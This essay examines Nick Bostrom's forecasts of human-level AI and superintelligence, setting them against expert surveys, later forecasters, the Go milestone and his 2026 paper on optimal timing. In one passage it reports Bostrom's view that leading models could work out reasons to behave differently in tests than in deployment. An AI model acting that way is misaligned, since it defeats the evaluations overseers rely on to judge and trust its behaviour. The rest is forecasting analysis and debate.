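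A deeper objection is that experts cannot predict AI at all. Armstrong and Sotala found that experts' predictions closely resembled both non-experts' predictions and past predictions that had failed. Luke Muehlhauser, in *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), thought expert surveys were of little use, partly because of who chooses to work on AI and answer such questions. One of the survey's results hints at the problem. Asked which approaches would contribute most to HLMI, 48% of respondents chose cognitive science, ahead of artificial neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large datasets (36%). Today's leading models rely mainly on the last three.

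Bostrom largely accepts this objection. He writes that experts have not predicted their own field well, and names the unreliability of their opinions as the biggest reason not to read too much into the survey. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts and has run larger surveys since, gives the best reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). She argues that governments have to decide whether to speed a technology up or regulate it, and each choice depends on a guess about the future. If nobody has a trustworthy model, guesses from many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

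Even if the experts are unreliable, Bostrom needs a reason to prefer his own view to that of 170 people. He has a good one for late dates, because the median respondent's 90% date is not the date by which the group as a whole gives a 90% chance. Suppose three experts put the chance of HLMI by 2075 at 97%, 90% and 60%. The median is 90%, but the average is 82%, and the average is the better guide for someone who doesn't know which expert to believe. In the survey, 28 respondents would not give HLMI a 90% chance by any date, so treating the experts' disagreement as real uncertainty leads towards Bostrom's later dates, even if he has no special insight.

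He has no such defence for his view that superintelligence would come quickly. He argues for that view later in the book, and researchers have remained split over it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. The 2012–13 survey found a similar split. AGI researchers gave a 90% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI, while the most cited authors gave 50%.

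### How wording moves the answers, and what later surveys found

Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey in 2016 and reported it in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). They wrote to authors at two leading machine-learning conferences and asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents gave dates for HLMI, which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's. Others gave dates for the full automation of labour, when machines could do the same for every occupation. The two dates were 77 years apart, although they should be close together because an occupation consists of tasks. The gap remained when Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey.

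| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The form of the question also affects the dates people give. Grace and her colleagues asked some people for the year in which the chance would reach a given level, and others for the chance by a given year. The second form tends to produce later dates. Müller and Bostrom used only the first, so the dates in their survey may be somewhat earlier than the same people would have given if asked the second way.

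Selection bias is less of a worry in these surveys. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues, paid those who took part, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% replied. Their date for HLMI was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also reports this shift and warns about how much the framing affects the answers. AI Impacts sums up the results of its 2024 survey in the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

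In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most panelists would agree that AGI existed (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happened by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, gave 2047.

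Because the experts' dates are conditional on AGI arriving at all, their figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%) and even odds only in the later 2050s. They were also predicting a consensus, which could lag behind the technology, and a machine much better than a typical worker. On the other hand, their definition leaves out physical work, which HLMI included. These differences make it impossible to say whether the panel was more or less optimistic than Müller and Bostrom's respondents.

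Still, the headline dates are no longer receding in the way Bostrom described. The experts surveyed in 2012–13 thought HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving within 27 to 37 years. AI Impacts' respondents, who were asked about a harder target, put the same odds at 45 years away in 2016 and 24 years away in 2023.

Recent forecasters have also mostly underestimated AI progress, the opposite of the error Bostrom described. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation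 could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a smaller error of the same kind. It expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert about 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluation group METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

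Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that one group's median forecast was mostly accurate for a set of tests related to AI research. But Epoch describes the group as, roughly, junior AI professionals who expected HLMI by 2040, so they were more optimistic than most of the experts in the larger surveys.

### A small test: Go

Bostrom's chapter contains one extrapolation that can now be checked. In a table of game-playing programs, he noted that by 2012 the best Go programs had reached 6 dan in fast games, the level of a very strong amateur, and had been improving by about one dan a year. If that continued, he wrote, they might beat the human world champion "in about a decade", or around 2022.

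In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, by three games to none. Bostrom had expected a wait of ten years, and it took four or five. He had made his date conditional on the existing rate of improvement, but progress sped up when DeepMind combined the tree search used in earlier programs with deep neural networks that learned to judge positions and suggest moves. One board game is weak evidence about AI as a whole, but the error came from the method he used in 1997, projecting a steady trend forward, and this time it made his date too late.

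## Remarks since 2015: short timelines cannot be ruled out

Bostrom does not appear to have published a probability that superintelligence will arrive by a given date since his 2008 postscript. Most of his remarks on timing since *Superintelligence* come from interviews, often paraphrased by a journalist. Over about a decade, he went from expecting human-level AI to take half a century to refusing to rule out superintelligence within a year or two.

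### From fifty years to one or two

In a 2014 profile, HOUSE magazine gave Bostrom's estimate for human-level AI as fifty to sixty years away, or between 2064 and 2074. This is well after the median dates in his expert survey, which fits his view at the time that the experts put too little probability on late dates. But the estimate comes from a summary of a conversation, and he might have given a different year if asked for a median.

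The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) quotes Bostrom as saying that "the very long-term future of humanity may be relatively easy to predict". The remark doesn't help to date superintelligence, since someone can be sure that machines will eventually overtake people without knowing in which decade. Martin Ford, who interviewed Bostrom and 22 others for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), asked them for the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of arriving. Only the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2029) and the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2200) let him print their answers under their names, so the book gives no date for Bostrom.

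Bostrom's first book after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 was *Deep Utopia* (2024). It is about how people would find meaning once machines did all the necessary work, not about when superintelligence will arrive. He discussed the book on a podcast with Spencer Greenberg.

In his clearest statement on timing, a 2025 interview with Adam Ford, Bostrom said of superintelligence that we "can't be confident it couldn't happen" within a year or two. He thought a longer wait was more likely, but that a single missing insight might be enough to start rapid progress. AI companies already had large trained models and the computers to run them, so a lab that found the right idea could use it almost at once.

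This argument differs from the hardware case of 1997 and depends heavily on how many insights are missing. Suppose, for illustration, that each insight takes five years on average and that researchers must find them one after another. The chance of finding all of them within two years is then about 33% if one is missing, but below 1% if three are. Bostrom's argument requires only a reasonable chance that the number is small, and nobody knows enough to rule that out.

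In 2026, Bostrom told Gulan Media, in *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, that superintelligence was "now near enough that it is a concern for the present generation as well". This could still mean a fairly long timeline, since many people alive today will still be alive in the 2070s. He also expected developments to be "rapid". He told Raskin in *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, also from 2026, that "all human skills will be surpassed", but gave no date.

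In July 2026 he appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast. Shortform's *#2525* (2026), a written summary of the episode, reports that he and Rogan agreed that nobody could be confident anymore that superintelligence was decades away. It could take less than ten years, and two or four were "not off the table". According to the summary, Bostrom also said that computing power for AI was growing by about 240% a year, or doubling roughly every seven months, because of higher spending as well as better chips.

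The longer version of the same summary says only that Bostrom can't rule out superintelligence within a few years. The condensed version says that it could emerge "within just a few years rather than decades", which someone reading quickly would take to mean that he expects it that soon.

### What the 2025 remark commits him to

Bostrom can't be confident that superintelligence won't arrive within two years, so he must give it more than a negligible chance. If confident means at least 95% sure, he must put the chance above 5%, and if it means at least 90% sure, above 10%. He must also put it below 50%, because he thinks a longer wait is more likely.

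Many different forecasts are consistent with the claim that short timelines cannot be ruled out. The two forecasters in this table are invented, and for simplicity each assumes that superintelligence, if it hasn't arrived yet, has a fixed chance of arriving each year.

| Years after the remark | Chance of arrival by then: median of 2 years | Chance of arrival by then: median of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
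| 1 | 29% | 7% |
| 2 | 50% | 13% |
| 5 | 82% | 29% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 75% |

Neither forecaster can be 90% confident that superintelligence won't arrive in the next two years, so either could have said what Bostrom said. They would still live very differently. The one with the two-year median has little reason to start a ten-year research programme, while the other has an even chance of finishing one before superintelligence arrives.

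Bostrom said a longer wait is more likely, which implies a median of more than two years. The median could be three years or 25. On the same assumption, a median of 25 years still leaves a 5% chance of arrival within two years.

In 2025, the ten-year forecaster would put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at about 43%. Bostrom could therefore have made the remark while still holding his 2008 view that superintelligence by 2033 was less likely than not.

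### Can anything refute it?

An obvious complaint is that no outcome could show him to be wrong. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, he will not have made a mistake, because he never said it would arrive by then. He could also repeat the warning every year, so that the date keeps moving later, as it did with the twenty-year forecasts he described in 2014. Even decades of these warnings would be hard to evaluate. If the true chance of superintelligence arriving were 5% in every two-year period, there would still be a 60% chance that it would not arrive for twenty years.

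Others have made similar claims that are easier to check. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as an extinction threat. They wrote that they would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. Its absence in 2045 would therefore count against their view.

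Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development down, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*. A single year without such a superintelligence would not refute that estimate either. But if a forecaster gives many such estimates, others can check whether the events he puts at one in three happen about a third of the time.

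Bostrom's defenders can reply that a claim that is hard to refute can still be a good reason to prepare. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if superintelligence came within two years. It is worth buying if the chance of superintelligence coming that soon is above 5%, whether the median date is 2030 or 2050. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues similarly in a July 2026 interview with Wiblin. He can't rule out a wait of nine months, though he thinks a longer one is more likely, and he wants governments to hedge against an early arrival.

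The reply works well for cheap precautions. An expensive one, such as halting a large part of the industry, might make sense if the chance of early arrival is 45% but not if it is 5%, and Bostrom's remark is compatible with both. A government can infer from the remark that it should not plan only for a distant date, but not how much to spend preparing for an early one.

### Forecasters who give numbers

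The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is much bolder. It unanimously predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Such AI would fall only a little short of superintelligence as Bostrom defines it.

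Their main evidence also differs from Bostrom's. He relied on what one new insight might do, while they estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab and expect the effect to grow as the systems improve. Unlike a possible insight, a measured speed-up can support a probability estimate, but only if the measurement is right and the gains don't run into the diminishing returns Hanson described in 1998.

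The head of the project, Daniel Kokotajlo, discussed the question with another AI researcher, Ege Erdil, that same month. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance that AI more competent than any human expert would exist before 2029, while Erdil saw a chance of about 20%. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

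Both forecasts are consistent with what Bostrom told Rogan. If he still believes, as he did in 2025, that a wait of more than two years is more likely than a shorter one, he disagrees with Kokotajlo, though perhaps not by much. By the start of 2029, we should have some evidence about whether Kokotajlo's forecast was right and a little about Erdil's, but we will have almost none about Bostrom's.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants estimated, among other things, the chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Superforecasters put it at 1%. Making one person the judge avoids an argument over the definition of AGI, but the forecast then depends partly on him. AGI might arrive without his saying so, or he might use a looser definition than other people.

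Bostrom does not appear to have affirmed so far that AGI exists, and in 2026 he implied that it does not. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that "we are not yet in a position to launch full AGI" (Bostrom, 2026). The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would affirm it by 2030, but they made that estimate before ChatGPT came out, and it now looks too low. If Erdil is right that there is a 20% chance of AI beyond any human expert before 2029, then the chance that Bostrom will affirm the lesser achievement of AGI by 2030 is probably well above 1%.

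### The language test

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that anyone who built a machine that understood language as well as a human adult would in all likelihood either already have general human-level AI or be very close to it. Understanding ordinary speech takes knowledge of objects, motives, jokes and much else, so he thought a machine could hardly do it without the rest of human intelligence.

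By late 2026, language models could hold long conversations on almost any subject and solve open problems in mathematics. Bostrom told Gulan Media that the leading models were becoming capable of strategic thinking. They could, for example, work out that they might have reason to behave differently in tests than in use.

AI systems still could not do everything that people can, including some chores that a twelve-year-old can do. According to Patel, Erdil expects AI to need until 2027 to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam, or to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

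When Gulan Media asked Bostrom which of his beliefs he had become less confident about, he said he had not expected AI to be roughly human-level and converse in natural language for "at least several years" before superintelligence. He was also surprised by how human-like the systems were.

There are two ways to defend the book's claim. One is to deny that the models understand language as well as an adult does. This is possible, since they sometimes make mistakes that few adults would make, but it gets harder to maintain as they improve. The other is to say that the step was short in technical terms but took a while. The four years since ChatGPT are not long for a field that began in the 1950s, and if only one insight is missing, as Bostrom suggested in 2025, the step may still turn out to be short.

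Bostrom's claim has held up well on generality but less well on the shortness of the last step. Systems trained mainly to predict text learned to program, do mathematics and plan, roughly as one would expect if understanding language requires understanding much else. The apparent length of the last step is also weak evidence against his 2014 view that superintelligence would follow quickly once machines reached human level. The evidence is weak because, by his own account, full AGI has not arrived.

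His update makes the last stage longer, but his overall timeline has become shorter since 2014. Machines learned to converse decades before the date HOUSE magazine reported for human-level AI, and this outweighs the few years his update adds at the end.

### When superintelligence should arrive

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about when people should want superintelligence to arrive, not when it will. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive will eventually die, and about 170,000 people do so every day. A superintelligence might cure ageing, but it might kill everyone if it did not serve human interests.

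His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live for about 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching increases life expectancy if:

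(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The result depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would give a break-even risk of 33%.

Bostrom then considers waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He puts the pause after AGI because researchers would learn fastest with the actual system to study. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

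All of this considers only the interests of people who already exist. Extinction would be a much greater loss if the people who might live in future centuries also count, and Bostrom told Gulan Media that someone who counts them might favour "a somewhat more patient approach". The paper leaves that analysis for later work.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds it indefensible that Bostrom's paper leaves out the people who might live in the far future. The omission shocked him because Bostrom's earlier writing had emphasised how enormous their number could be. He thinks the paper will encourage companies to rush, while its stated limits allow Bostrom to deny having recommended anything. He also objects that most people would not accept a 95% or even a 1% risk of everyone dying in exchange for a chance to live to a thousand, and that Bostrom says nothing about asking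 for their consent.

Bostrom has replied to similar criticism that he does not claim this moral view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it could be one part of a more complex view and is worth working out by itself. This is normal practice in philosophy, and he states the restriction openly in the paper. But in the opening pages he calls the comparison with Russian roulette "misplaced" without repeating the restriction, so Häggström has reason to worry about how people will use the paper. Häggström's point about consent also stands even if every number in the paper is right, because a calculation of what would benefit people does not show that anyone may take the risk on their behalf.

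In the paper, Bostrom works through cases in which AGI is 0, 5, 10 or 20 years away, but he gives none of them a probability and does not forecast when AGI will arrive. He also mentions scenarios in which it takes several decades, which would leave more time for medicine to slow ageing without AGI.

In his 2025 paper on open global investment, Bostrom proposes that investors around the world should be able to buy shares in the companies building AGI, so that rival countries would gain from each other's success. He told Gulan Media that the plan was comparatively feasible because it would use existing property law and institutions. That would be an advantage if AGI were only a few years away, since governments might not have time to negotiate a treaty or set up an international agency. However, the case for shared ownership does not depend on AGI arriving soon.
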